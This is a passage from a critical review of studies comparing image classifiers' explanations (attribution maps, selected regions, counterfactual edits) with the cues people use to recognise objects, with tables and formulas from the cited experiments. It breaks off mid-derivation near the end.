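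The measured agreement between a network and people can depend heavily on the attribution method. In an appendix to their study of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollout for a vision transformer. Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final result. The transformer's correlation with ClickMe was 0.39 with rollout, compared with about 0.19 with gradients, or 28.7 percent of the noise ceiling. The rollout result was also well above the correlation of about 0.25 that DenseNet121 reached with gradients.

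Rollout also removed the difference between two versions of the transformer, one with ordinary training and one with extra training to make its gradients match the ClickMe maps. The second version scored far higher with gradients (72.6 percent of the ceiling), but with rollout it scored slightly lower than the first (0.38). Fel and colleagues suggest that the extra training changed how the network turns visual information into a decision, not where it gets that information. This is plausible, since rollout ignores the label and would give the same map for "duck" as for "pond". Rollout's higher score therefore doesn't prove that the gradient map was wrong, but it does mean that a transformer's ranking against a convolutional network can depend on which map is used for the transformer.

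### Gaze on birds, X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues provide another test by applying several methods to the same network. They compared recorded human gaze with three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba. The images were photographs of 200 bird species, chest X-rays with three possible diagnoses, and faces showing emotions. None of the networks was trained on the gaze data.

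For ResNet-50, they used Grad-CAM and two related methods that need no gradients. Score-CAM weights each filter by the network's score when only the area where that filter responds is visible, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score falls when the filter is switched off. For the other two networks, they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives the maps' Pearson correlation with gaze on the test pictures, followed by the network's accuracy in percent. In the "frozen" transformer, they kept nearly all the weights at their ImageNet values and trained only the final part on the new task.

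| Network and map | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 / 84.5 | 0.15 / 78.5 | 0.68 / 96.3 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 / 84.5 | 0.35 / 78.5 | 0.71 / 96.3 |
| Transformer, relevance | 0.60 / 87.6 | 0.16 / 81.3 | 0.46 / 97.9 |
| Frozen transformer, relevance | 0.57 / 83.7 | −0.04 / 73.8 | 0.28 / 70.2 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance | 0.13 / 84.3 | −0.01 / 63.6 | −0.11 / 97.2 |

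On X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM more than doubled the correlation for ResNet-50, although the network and the gaze data stayed the same. The switch also changed how ResNet-50 ranked against the frozen transformer on a second measure used by Stefani and colleagues. This measure is based on a symmetric relative of Kullback–Leibler divergence and ranges from 0 for maps with nothing in common to 1 for identical maps. On X-rays, the frozen transformer scored 0.65, while ResNet-50 scored 0.55 with Grad-CAM and 0.74 with Score-CAM.

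For birds and faces, the convolutional network led with every method, but its lead may be partly due to the kind of map used. Grad-CAM and related methods enlarge a grid of 14 by 14 cells into smooth blobs like those in gaze maps, whereas the transformer's maps have 28 by 28 cells and sharper spots. No method appears in the table for both kinds of network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the map.

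Vision Mamba had the highest overlap of all on X-rays (0.82) but almost no correlation with gaze. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the map covers the right region but assigns the wrong intensities within it. But if the radiologist looked over most of the X-ray, a nearly uniform map that singled out no part of the image would score the same. On birds and faces, Vision Mamba scored low on both measures.

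The three sets of gaze data were also collected under different conditions. Participants with no knowledge of birds compared two similar species before seeing each bird photograph, so they were looking for what separates one species from another. The X-ray gaze came from a single radiologist. The people who looked at faces had no task. They looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the convolutional network's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. These viewers weren't asked to read expressions, although Stefani and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a difference in how people and networks read them. Free-viewing gaze is a poor substitute for the cues people regard as essential. In the Clicktionary study, maps of where people direct their attention in free viewing correlated at only 0.14 with the regions that players revealed.

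### Learning to label pictures and learning what pictures look like

ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one agrees better with people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* keeps the architecture and the data the same and varies only the training goal. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $x$, which is called discriminative training. A generative model learns how probable the picture itself is. A single network can learn both, because

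$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The researchers rescaled the two terms so that neither would dominate, then weighted the first by $1 - \alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$. They trained eleven networks on ImageNet, from $\alpha = 0$ (purely discriminative) to $\alpha = 1$ (purely generative) in steps of 0.1, and compared each with the ClickMe maps using the same score as Fel and colleagues.

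Agreement was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. The purely discriminative network produced scattered, fragmented maps. At 0.3 the maps concentrated on parts of the object that people had also marked, and at higher values they became less focused again. In five other comparisons with people, including judgements of gloss and uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, the best values were higher, from about 0.5 to 0.8, but still between the extremes.

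One of those comparisons used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks kept choosing the outline more often as $\alpha$ increased, up to nearly 70 percent of the time, while people chose it about 96 percent of the time. The networks that relied most on shape were therefore not the ones whose maps agreed best with ClickMe.

The paper describes the ClickMe score as a direct probe of the visual evidence that a network uses, which is too strong. To save computation, the networks worked on compressed codes of the pictures, and a separate decoder carried the gradient back to the pixels, so the maps depend on the decoder as well. As the paper defines it, the map also follows the network's energy for the whole picture, which combines the scores $f_y$ of all the labels. Its gradient is, apart from the sign,

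$$\nabla_x \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla_x f_y(x)$$

The attribution map is nearly the gradient for one label when the network is almost certain of that label, but it mixes evidence for several labels when the network is less certain. If certainty changes with $\alpha$, some of the rise and fall in agreement with the human maps may come from changes in what the attribution map measures, rather than in which cues the network uses. The experiment still shows that networks with the same architecture and data can differ in how well they agree with the human maps because of the training goal alone.

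### Models that describe pictures

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison to models that write about pictures. Such a model has an encoder, which processes the picture, and a decoder, which produces the words. The researchers built four models by pairing each of two encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with each of two decoders (a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word). They trained all four on the same captions.

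The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs that each included at least one person. In the Describe task, 22 people described the scene. In the Social task, 27 people picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models did the same tasks, and the researchers compared the decoder's attention weights with people's gaze. These weights determine how much each patch contributes to the information the decoder receives. Unlike an attribution map, they do not measure how a patch affects the output.

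The table gives rank correlations as a percentage of the average correlation between two participants. The last two columns exclude the agreement that an average gaze map from the other photographs can predict.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Transformer + LSTM | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
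| Convolutional + transformer | 74 | 61 | 54 | 48 |
| Transformer + transformer | 57 | 48 | 52 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| Average gaze map | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
| Outlines of people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |

The choice of decoder explained 43 percent of the variance in agreement and the choice of encoder 9 percent. LSTM decoders agreed better with people than transformer decoders did, even though Christian and colleagues used whichever of each transformer decoder's 32 sets of attention weights matched gaze best. The two types of decoder also differed in size and depth, so the type of attention may not be the only reason for the difference in agreement.

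The best captioning model scored 89 percent and DenseNet121 scored 38 percent, but their raw correlations were about the same, at 0.22 to 0.24 and 0.25 respectively. Most of the difference in scores comes from the level of human agreement that each study used as a ceiling. Christian and colleagues divided by the agreement between two individuals, which was 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other, while Fel and colleagues divided by the agreement between two large groups, which was 0.66. The raw correlations are not strictly comparable either, because one person's gaze is noisier than an average over many people.

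A model could also agree closely with human gaze without being very selective. The LSTM decoders spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, whereas people's gaze concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. A rank correlation can still be high because it ignores how much the weights differ. In the Describe task, the average gaze map, which contains nothing about the specific photograph, matched people's gaze better than all four models did. In the Social task, a simple outline of the people in the photograph also beat all four. If viewers look at the people in a photograph and a model's attention rises slightly in the same places, the two agree, but this is little evidence that the model has found what matters for the answer.

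People's gaze maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.66 on the same photograph. The LSTM decoders' maps, which best matched where people looked, changed less between tasks than people's did (a correlation of about 0.75), while the transformer decoders' maps changed much more (about 0.35).

### Accuracy and agreement in newer models

In 2025, the group behind ClickMe published *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, which reports that agreement with primate vision on three benchmarks is levelling off, and in some cases falling, as networks reach or pass human accuracy. This claim is more careful than the one from 2022 and better supported.

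Fel and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the decline. Networks may have become better than people at labelling ImageNet, or they may have learned shortcuts that work only because of quirks in the dataset. The researchers considered shortcuts at least as likely, since many ImageNet labels are wrong or doubtful. If so, the decline is specific to ImageNet and not necessarily a result of higher accuracy.

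The study of birds, X-rays and faces gives a small counterexample. Stefani and colleagues argue that accuracy and alignment do not rise and fall together, because freezing the transformer improved its overlap with gaze on X-rays (from 0.48 to 0.65) but lowered its accuracy. On Pearson's correlation, however, the more accurate, fully trained version matched gaze better in all three domains. This comparison is cleaner than most because both versions had the same architecture, attribution method and gaze data. It shows what happens when a network learns a task better, but it does not test whether the newest designs differ from older ones.

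The two large pretrained models in the captioning study do not show a trend either. With the centre bias removed, Molmo agreed with people better than any of the four small models did, while Qwen3.5 did worse than most of them. Neither is an ImageNet classifier, so their results cannot be added to the 2022 curve. For gradient maps on ImageNet, the evidence still favours a plateau or a decline in agreement with people among the most accurate networks. It is unclear whether those networks also rely less on the cues people regard as essential. Applying several attribution methods to the same large set of networks would show whether the ranking of the networks depends on the method.

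Another approach compares behaviour instead of maps. In *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) propose keeping only the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and testing whether the network and people succeed and fail on the same reduced pictures. In a trial run, they reduced pictures using ResNet-50's attribution maps and found a correlation of 0.65, but they used AlexNet, an older network, in place of people.

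## Experiments in which people name the object from the selected parts

Alghetaa and colleagues used a second network instead of people, but other researchers have run such experiments with people. If an explanation keeps the cues essential for recognising a duck, someone who sees only those parts should be able to say "duck". This test measures recognition directly, so people don't need to know which parts they use.

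A correct answer shows that the visible part was a sufficient cue for that person, but not that it was a necessary one. Müller and colleagues describe a reverse experiment that would test for necessary cues, in which researchers hide the highest-scoring parts and check whether people then fail to name the object. Most of the evidence, however, comes from experiments that show people only the selected parts.

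People's ability to name an object from a part does not show that the classifier used that part. If a classifier recognizes ducks by the water around them, people can easily name the duck from an unfaithful map that marks the bill, but will probably fail with a faithful one that marks the water. To tell faithful maps from unfaithful ones, researchers have to run the classifier on the same parts. They also need a control with randomly chosen parts, because people can often guess an object from very little.

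### Cut-outs of everyday objects

Schuessler and Weiß ran a pilot study with photographs of seven everyday objects. They made two cut-outs for each object. One showed the regions that a volunteer had marked, and the other showed the regions that LIME had selected to explain the label from Inception v3, a convolutional network. They printed the cut-outs on paper and smoothed the edges by hand. Twenty researchers from various disciplines each saw one of the two cut-outs for every object and wrote down what they thought the object was. Fifteen of them returned their questionnaires.

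Schuessler and Weiß call these cut-outs "anchors", but they did not use the anchors algorithm. They report no test of whether the network would still give its label to the cut-out, so the study shows only what was enough for people to name the object.

Participants identified the object in 75.64 percent of cases when the cut-out explained a correct label, and in 18.52 percent when it explained a wrong one. Schuessler and Weiß conclude that the cut-outs seem to reduce images to their essential parts. The 75.64 percent supports this to some extent, but the contrast with wrong labels adds little. If a classifier mislabels a bottle opener as a key, the cut-out explaining that label should look like a key, so people should have trouble identifying the bottle opener. Objects that are easy to mislabel are probably also hard to recognise from any of their parts. Random cut-outs of the same objects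 would have been a better comparison.

A direct comparison of the human and LIME cut-outs would better test whether explanations find essential cues. Schuessler and Weiß report only significant results, which do not include a difference in recognition between these two groups. However, with 15 people and seven objects, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants also rated how much they would trust a classifier that had produced each cut-out. Schuessler and Weiß write in their abstract that human-made explanations received 79 percent higher trust ratings, but that figure matches the difference between correct labels (3.89 on average) and wrong ones (2.17). Human cut-outs were rated 28 percent higher than LIME cut-outs (3.83 versus 2.99).

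When participants saw one cut-out at a time, they could barely tell whether a person or an algorithm had made it (57 percent correct). When they saw both cut-outs next to the original photograph, they were right 83 percent of the time. Some said that people had paid attention to the overall shape and to which parts occurred together, while the algorithm had picked out patterns within smaller areas. They expected each explanation to fit their intuition, but did not expect the two to overlap.

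### Uncovering a picture step by step

Uncovering a picture gradually also shows how much of it people need. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, gradually uncovered 102 photographs from 17 categories, such as horses, school buses and airliners. Each round began with an almost black picture. More pixels appeared every four seconds, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. Participants had one minute to type the category, and they could guess as often as they liked and consult a list of the categories. 76 people registered, and participants completed 3,836 rounds.

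Three of the four rankings came from explanations of networks, and the fourth came from the ClickMe maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion explained the labels that a ResNet-50 assigned. The third explanation came from ProtoPNet, a separate kind of classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical parts learned from the training images, and which was built here on a ResNet-50. Dawoud and colleagues used only its map of where the best-matching typical part appeared in the picture.

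| Ranking | Rounds with a correct answer | Average guesses | Average pixels visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 1.63 | 3,007 |
| Relevance propagation | 84% | 1.49 | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 1.49 | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 1.55 | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet's lead is probably due in part to the larger area it showed, which could reach a sixth of the picture. Relevance propagation and occlusion stopped at 10 percent, or at the size of the ClickMe map if that was larger. The ClickMe rounds stopped once they had shown every pixel that players had marked, even if that was well under 10 percent. People therefore sometimes saw less of the picture with the ClickMe map than with any of the others, so 81 percent may understate how well ClickMe players chose.

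Relevance propagation did about as well as the human maps without closely resembling them. Its rank correlation with the ClickMe maps was nearly always positive but seldom strong. For occlusion and ProtoPNet the correlation was often around zero or slightly negative. The best method also varied from picture to picture. People needed the fewest pixels with ClickMe on 43 photographs, with occlusion on 29, with relevance propagation on 16 and with ProtoPNet on 14. Occlusion had the lowest recognition rate overall, but among the three machine rankings it most often required the fewest pixels.

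Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods give people a nearly equivalent depth of understanding. But they measured whether people recognised the object, and a person can recognise a school bus without learning anything about why the network did. Having only 17 categories to choose from also made the task easier, since a patch of yellow may be enough to pick "school bus". Without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

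### Segments chosen by people and by networks

*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task, in which people typed an object's name without a list of options. The researchers divided 300 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories into 50 segments each. Five people per photograph clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, most important first. The instructions encouraged them to include context. The researchers used Shapley values to rank the segments for three networks: VGG19, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, which combines the Inception design with connections that skip layers.

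A second group of people then saw the segments one at a time, in one of the four orders, and guessed the object. They earned a bonus if they needed fewer segments than others who saw the same photograph in the same order. After 25 segments, the whole photograph appeared. Zhang and colleagues classed each photograph as easy or difficult based on how hard people found it under the most helpful order.

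| Order chosen by | Segments needed, easy | Segments needed, difficult | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet | 8.7 | 14.3 | 222 |
| Inception | 10.7 | 15.5 | 236 |
| VGG | 13.1 | 15.8 | 244 |

Müller and colleagues cite this study as showing that people need fewer machine-chosen than human-chosen segments, but this was true of only one of the three networks, Inception-ResNet. Its order was better than the human order on easy photographs, especially at the start, with people recognising 62 photographs within five segments, compared with 33 for the human order. On difficult photographs the two orders were about equal, with a median of 13.9 segments for the human order and 15.0 for Inception-ResNet's.

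The averages also cover different photographs, because each includes only those that people recognised. A hard picture therefore raises an order's average if people eventually recognise it, but is left out if they never do. This may partly explain VGG's high averages. VGG's order also had an advantage late in the game, because its Shapley values ranked nearly every segment, while the other orders ran out of ranked segments and continued at random.

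Inception-ResNet's advantage did not come from closer agreement with people's choices. On easy photographs, people had selected 87 percent of its five highest-ranked segments, compared with 89 percent for Inception, whose order was less helpful than the human one. For VGG the figure was 43 percent, close to the roughly 36 percent expected from a random choice, since people selected about 18 of the 50 segments. Yet people who saw VGG's order needed only three or four more segments on easy photographs than people who saw the human order. People can evidently recognize an object from many different sets of segments.

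Zhang and colleagues attribute Inception-ResNet's success to context. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people first chose segments of the garment, while the networks also chose the women's faces and hands. A patch of patterned silk could be a curtain, but next to a face and a hand it is probably clothing. Context did not help with a boathouse, where people chose segments of the building, which identified it better than the sky, river and grass that the networks favoured.

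People may use more context than they realize, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the first group already knew the object's name and was asked which segments helped them identify it, not which would help a stranger guess it. Someone who knows that the picture shows a kimono has no reason to point out that a person is wearing it. Zhang and colleagues say that a differently worded task might have led to different choices. The Clicktionary game avoids this problem because teachers choose parts for a partner who can't see the picture.

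### Showing the same regions to people and the network

None of these three studies reports how the classifier responded to the parts that people saw, but Müller and colleagues tested both people and the classifier. They showed only 5 percent of each of the 60 photographs from their study of gaze and drawing, and blacked out the rest. The visible region came from people's deliberate gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI. XRAI adds up the gradient at each pixel as a blank picture gradually turns into the photograph, then scores whole segments so that the map consists of connected areas. They applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to the same network, a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

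In the first experiment, 24 people read a label such as "desert", saw a region and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. This was easier than naming the object. A wrong label often belonged to a different kind of picture, so a person could rule out "desert" for a dark square without recognising the square as a computer monitor. In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, a wrong label always came from the same kind of picture, such as "wheat field" for a desert or "windmill" for a lighthouse.

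The table gives the percentage of correct answers in this second experiment, followed by how often the network's top five labels for the same regions included the right one.

| Region chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96 / 35 | 94 / 0 | 87 / 5 |
| Drawing | 96 / 80 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 85 / 30 | 94 / 0 | 85 / 15 |
| XRAI | 93 / 50 | 84 / 0 | 81 / 0 |

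The better explanation method depended on the type of picture. For objects, people made about twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI, probably because Grad-CAM tended to show only the base of a lighthouse or windmill. For indoor scenes, people did as well with Grad-CAM as with the human-chosen regions, and much worse with XRAI. Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on a dining table, whereas XRAI tended to highlight areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and windows, which occur in many rooms. In pictures of wheat fields, XRAI sometimes highlighted a tree.

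In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each region depicted its category, from 1 to 10. The ratings followed the same pattern. For objects, drawings received 9.7, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM received 7.2, drawings 6.8 and XRAI 4.5.

People chose between two answers and the network had 365 labels, so the levels of the two numbers in each cell are not comparable, but their patterns across cells are. For objects, the regions that people drew were more useful to the network than the regions from its own explanations. Müller and colleagues cite a similar result from Rong and colleagues, in which a network could tell bird species apart from a smaller area when the area came from human gaze than when it came from an explanation. Either the explanation methods missed the best parts, or the parts with the highest scores do not form a sufficient set.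 The second is quite possible, since neither method searches for such a set.

For indoor scenes, the network failed with every region, including those that explained its own labels. People could tell a dining room from an office by the dishes, but the network needed much more of the room. Its accuracy on indoor scenes rose as Müller and colleagues enlarged the regions. Once the regions covered about a quarter of the picture or more, the network did best with XRAI, the method whose small regions people had found least useful. For objects, larger regions made the network less accurate. The ranking of the methods can therefore depend on the size of the regions tested.

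The black surroundings may also have affected the network more than people. Regions from gaze and from drawing overlapped a good deal, and people did about equally well with both, but the network did far worse with gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect it had trouble with the scattered blobs that make up a gaze region. If so, some of its failures are due to how the researchers masked the picture rather than to missing cues.

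### The smallest parts that are enough

A part that people recognise may still contain much more than they need. To find the minimum, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of the people tested could no longer name the object. They used no explanation method and did not ask people which parts matter. The last version that most people recognise is a minimal recognisable image, which is close to Kelly and Chockler's definition of a sufficient set, with people in place of the classifier.

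Recognition dropped sharply at this point. The recognition gap is the difference between the proportion of people who recognise the minimal image and the proportion who recognise a slightly reduced version. If 90 percent recognise the first and 20 percent the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but 0.14 for the computer programs that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same crops. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes critical for recognition that the programs lacked.

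In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) objected that the crops had been chosen at the point where people fail, and that a network may fail at a different point. They repeated the search with BagNet-33 in place of people, following whichever crop the network recognised best. On the same original photographs, the network's gap was 0.99. They conclude that networks, like people, depend on precise details, and differ only in which details matter.

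The objection is sound, though the network's 0.99 does not show a sharper drop than people's 0.71. The human figure is a share of many people who differ from one another, while the network's figure is the change in one network's confidence, and networks tend to be overconfident. The sharp drop also matters for experiments with explanations, because if a map reveals only 5 percent of the picture and people fail to name the object, seeing slightly more of it might have been enough for most of them.

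The smallest sets of pixels that a network needs to classify a picture can be meaningless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for such sets in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Their method repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. They counted a set as sufficient if those pixels alone kept the network at least 99 percent confident and no smaller part of them did. The average set covered less than 5 percent of the picture, or about 50 scattered pixels.

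The researchers then kept exactly 5 percent of the pixels in each test picture. Three networks still labelled 92 to 95 percent of the pictures correctly, about as many as with the whole pictures. Four people who saw 100 such pictures labelled 19.2 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. They did better when more pixels were visible. Four people is a small sample, but the gap between people and networks is so large that adding participants would be unlikely to close it.

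Carter and colleagues' result is the reverse of what Müller and colleagues found with indoor scenes, which people recognised from 5 percent of the picture and the network didn't. Both experiments showed the same percentage of each picture, but Müller and colleagues used connected regions of large photographs, while Carter and colleagues used tiny photographs and showed separate pixels chosen to keep the network confident. In an earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues, which Müller and colleagues discuss, people also classified pictures more accurately from connected regions than from scattered ones.

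A set of pixels that is enough for one network to classify an image is usually not enough for another. A ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8 percent of its own subsets, each containing 5 percent of an image's pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly labelled only 25.8 percent of them. When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on such subsets alone, the networks reached nearly full accuracy on the subsets of new pictures. They take this as proof that the pixels contain real patterns in the data. But the first network determined which pixels stayed visible, so the new networks' accuracy may come partly from inferring its label from the pixels' positions, even if the colours carry little information about the object.

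### Context cues outside the top regions

Carter and colleagues also searched for sufficient sets in ImageNet photographs, using a faster method that masks many pixels at a time. On average, 9 percent of a photograph was enough to keep Inception v3 at least 90 percent confident. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. A person could not be expected to name the pizza from those pixels alone.

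The network may still use the pizza when it sees the whole photograph, since other sets may be sufficient too. On CIFAR-10, two search methods found sets in different places for the same networks, and one set lay along the bottom edge only because of how the search broke ties. People would recognise the pizza from a set in its middle but not from one along the edge of the plate, so the result of a naming experiment can depend on which set the search returns.

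The same problem is harder to notice with attribution maps, because researchers usually show people only the highest-scoring pixels. Dawoud and colleagues warn that limiting the explanation to the top 10 to 15 percent may remove evidence of "Clever Hans" behaviour. A classifier behaves this way when it gets the right answer from the wrong cue, like the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

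This can happen even with a faithful map. Suppose the duck fills 20 percent of a photograph and holds 60 percent of the attribution, while the pond fills the other 80 percent and holds the remaining 40 percent, with each share spread evenly. Each patch of duck scores six times as high as a patch of pond of the same size (60/20 against 40/80). If researchers uncover only the top-scoring 10 percent of the photograph, people see only duck and name it at once, although the hidden pond holds 40 percent of the attribution.

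If the visible part of the duck is not enough for the classifier, running the classifier on the same 10 percent would reveal the missing cue. If the duck and the water are each enough, researchers would also have to test the classifier on the pond without the bird.

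## Counterfactual images compared with people's own edits

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) collected counterfactual images that people made by editing pictures by hand, and compared them with the output of four counterfactual methods on the same pictures. More than a hundred such methods existed by then. Most were said to produce explanations that people find plausible, but researchers had tested only about 7 percent of the methods on people.

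### Editing digits and doodles

The pictures came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and QuickDraw, which contains doodles that people drew in 20 seconds. Delaney and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each collection. The digit network got 107 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, and the researchers picked 50 of these errors at random. The doodle network had learned five categories (bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas) and made 447 errors, of which the researchers picked 30.

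Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five people edited the doodles. Participants saw each picture with its correct label and the program's wrong one, such as a 5 that the program had labeled a 3. They then used a pen and an eraser to change the picture "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of those who edited digits received a stricter instruction to make the smallest changes needed. Together they produced 2,250 edited pictures. Each automated method generated only one counterfactual per picture, so Delaney and colleagues averaged the human edits of each picture and compared the average with that counterfactual.

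The first method, Min-Edit, uses Wachter and colleagues' search and measures distance as the total pixel change. CEM and VLK also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, to steer the search away from pictures unlike the training data. VLK also pulls the edit towards the average of five nearby examples of the right category. Revise searches only among pictures that a generative model can produce, so it redraws the whole digit.

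### How much people changed

Delaney and colleagues measured the size of an edit with two standard distances between the original picture $I$ and the edited one $I'$:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |I_i - I'_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - I'_i)^2}$$

Changing 4 pixels by 1 each gives an $L_1$ of 4 and an $L_2$ of 2. Changing 16 pixels by a quarter each gives the same $L_1$ but an $L_2$ of 1, so $L_2$ is smaller when the same total change is spread faintly over more of the picture.

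Designers of counterfactual methods usually consider an explanation better when it is closer to the original image. By that standard, people did worse than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK: people's edits to the digits were significantly larger in both $L_1$ and $L_2$ distance. Revise changed the digits more than people did in $L_1$ and about as much in $L_2$, as expected of a method that alters many pixels slightly.

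The participants told to edit minimally made smaller changes than the others, but they still changed far more than the methods designed for minimal edits. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do not make minimal edits even when told to. However, the task gave participants little chance to do so. In the procedure as described, they didn't see how the program would label an edited digit, so they couldn't know when they had changed enough. They also edited with a pen, which can add a stroke but can't brighten two hundred pixels by a few percent each.

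### How typical the results were

A second group of measures asks whether an edited picture is representative of the category it is supposed to belong to:

- Certainty is the network's average probability for the right label over many runs, each with a different random selection of its units switched off. The standard deviation over these runs shows how much the answer varies.
- IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on the right category and one on the category the program had wrongly chosen. It divides the first one's rebuilding error by the second one's, so a value below 1 means that the picture fits the right category better.
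- 10-LOF measures whether the picture lies in a region where real pictures are common. Higher is more typical.
- Substitutability treats the edited pictures as training data. A simple program labels each test picture like the most similar edited one, and its accuracy is expressed as a percentage of what it achieves with well-chosen real examples.

The table gives the values for digits, followed by those for doodles.

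| Measure | Min-Edit | CEM | VLK | Revise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty (higher is better) | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| 10-LOF (higher is better) | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
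| Substitutability (higher is better) | 42.7 / 41.3 | 43.2 / 41.5 | 49.3 / 45.9 | 45.8 / 49.4 | 50.1 / 56.0 |

The clearest difference is in the network's certainty. It gave the right digit an average probability of 0.94 after people's edits, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 after the four methods' edits. Part of this gap is by design, because a method that looks for the smallest change stops soon after the label flips. The 0.94 also shows that the parts people added or repaired, together with what was already in the picture, were enough for the network as well as for people to recognize the digit.

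The results on the other measures are less one-sided. On 10-LOF, Revise and VLK beat people on both collections, Revise by a wide margin. On doodles, Revise also had the best IM1, and both Revise and CEM had less variation than people. But Revise's low variation is not a strength here, because the network consistently gave its doodles a low probability, 0.16 on average with a variation of 0.03. Revise also failed to produce any counterfactual for many doodles, and its scores leave those cases out. On digits, people barely beat VLK in substitutability. The classifier used as the standard labels 75.57 percent of test digits correctly, so the two scores correspond to accuracies of about 38 percent for people and 37 percent for VLK.

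The third comparison was with prototypes, real training pictures that an algorithm picks because together they represent a category well. To measure similarity to them, Delaney and colleagues used the cosine between two gradients:

$$k(A,B) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(B)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(A)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(B)\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for its error on a picture. The value is high when training on picture $A$ would push the weights in the same direction as training on picture $B$, so it measures how similar the pictures are to the network rather than to a person. On both collections, people's edits were more similar to the prototypes than the edits made by any of the four methods.

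When the network labelled a doodle of a helicopter "mushroom", people added rotor blades. Three of the counterfactual methods changed a few pixels so slightly that the picture looked the same, and Revise found no counterfactual. When the network mistook an unfinished drawing of a pizza slice for a mushroom, people completed the slice. In general, participants added pixels more often than they erased them. Editing can therefore record an essential cue that is missing from the picture, a cue that people cannot mark on an importance map.

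### What the edits say about people's cues

Delaney and colleagues write that people prefer counterfactual explanations closer to prototypes, but no participant compared two explanations. The study asked them to help a program that had misread a 5, and the obvious way to help is to draw a clearer 5. Someone who wanted to find out what had misled the program might instead erase one suspicious stroke and try again. In the journal version of the study, Delaney and colleagues (2024) propose that differing "explanation goals" account for the gap between people and machines. That seems right, and it weakens the case for using participants' edits as the ground truth for every counterfactual method.

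Averaging also affects the comparison. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the edits that $n$ people made to one picture, $\bar x$ is their average and $p$ is any other picture, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert x_j - p\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar x - p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar x\rVert^2$$

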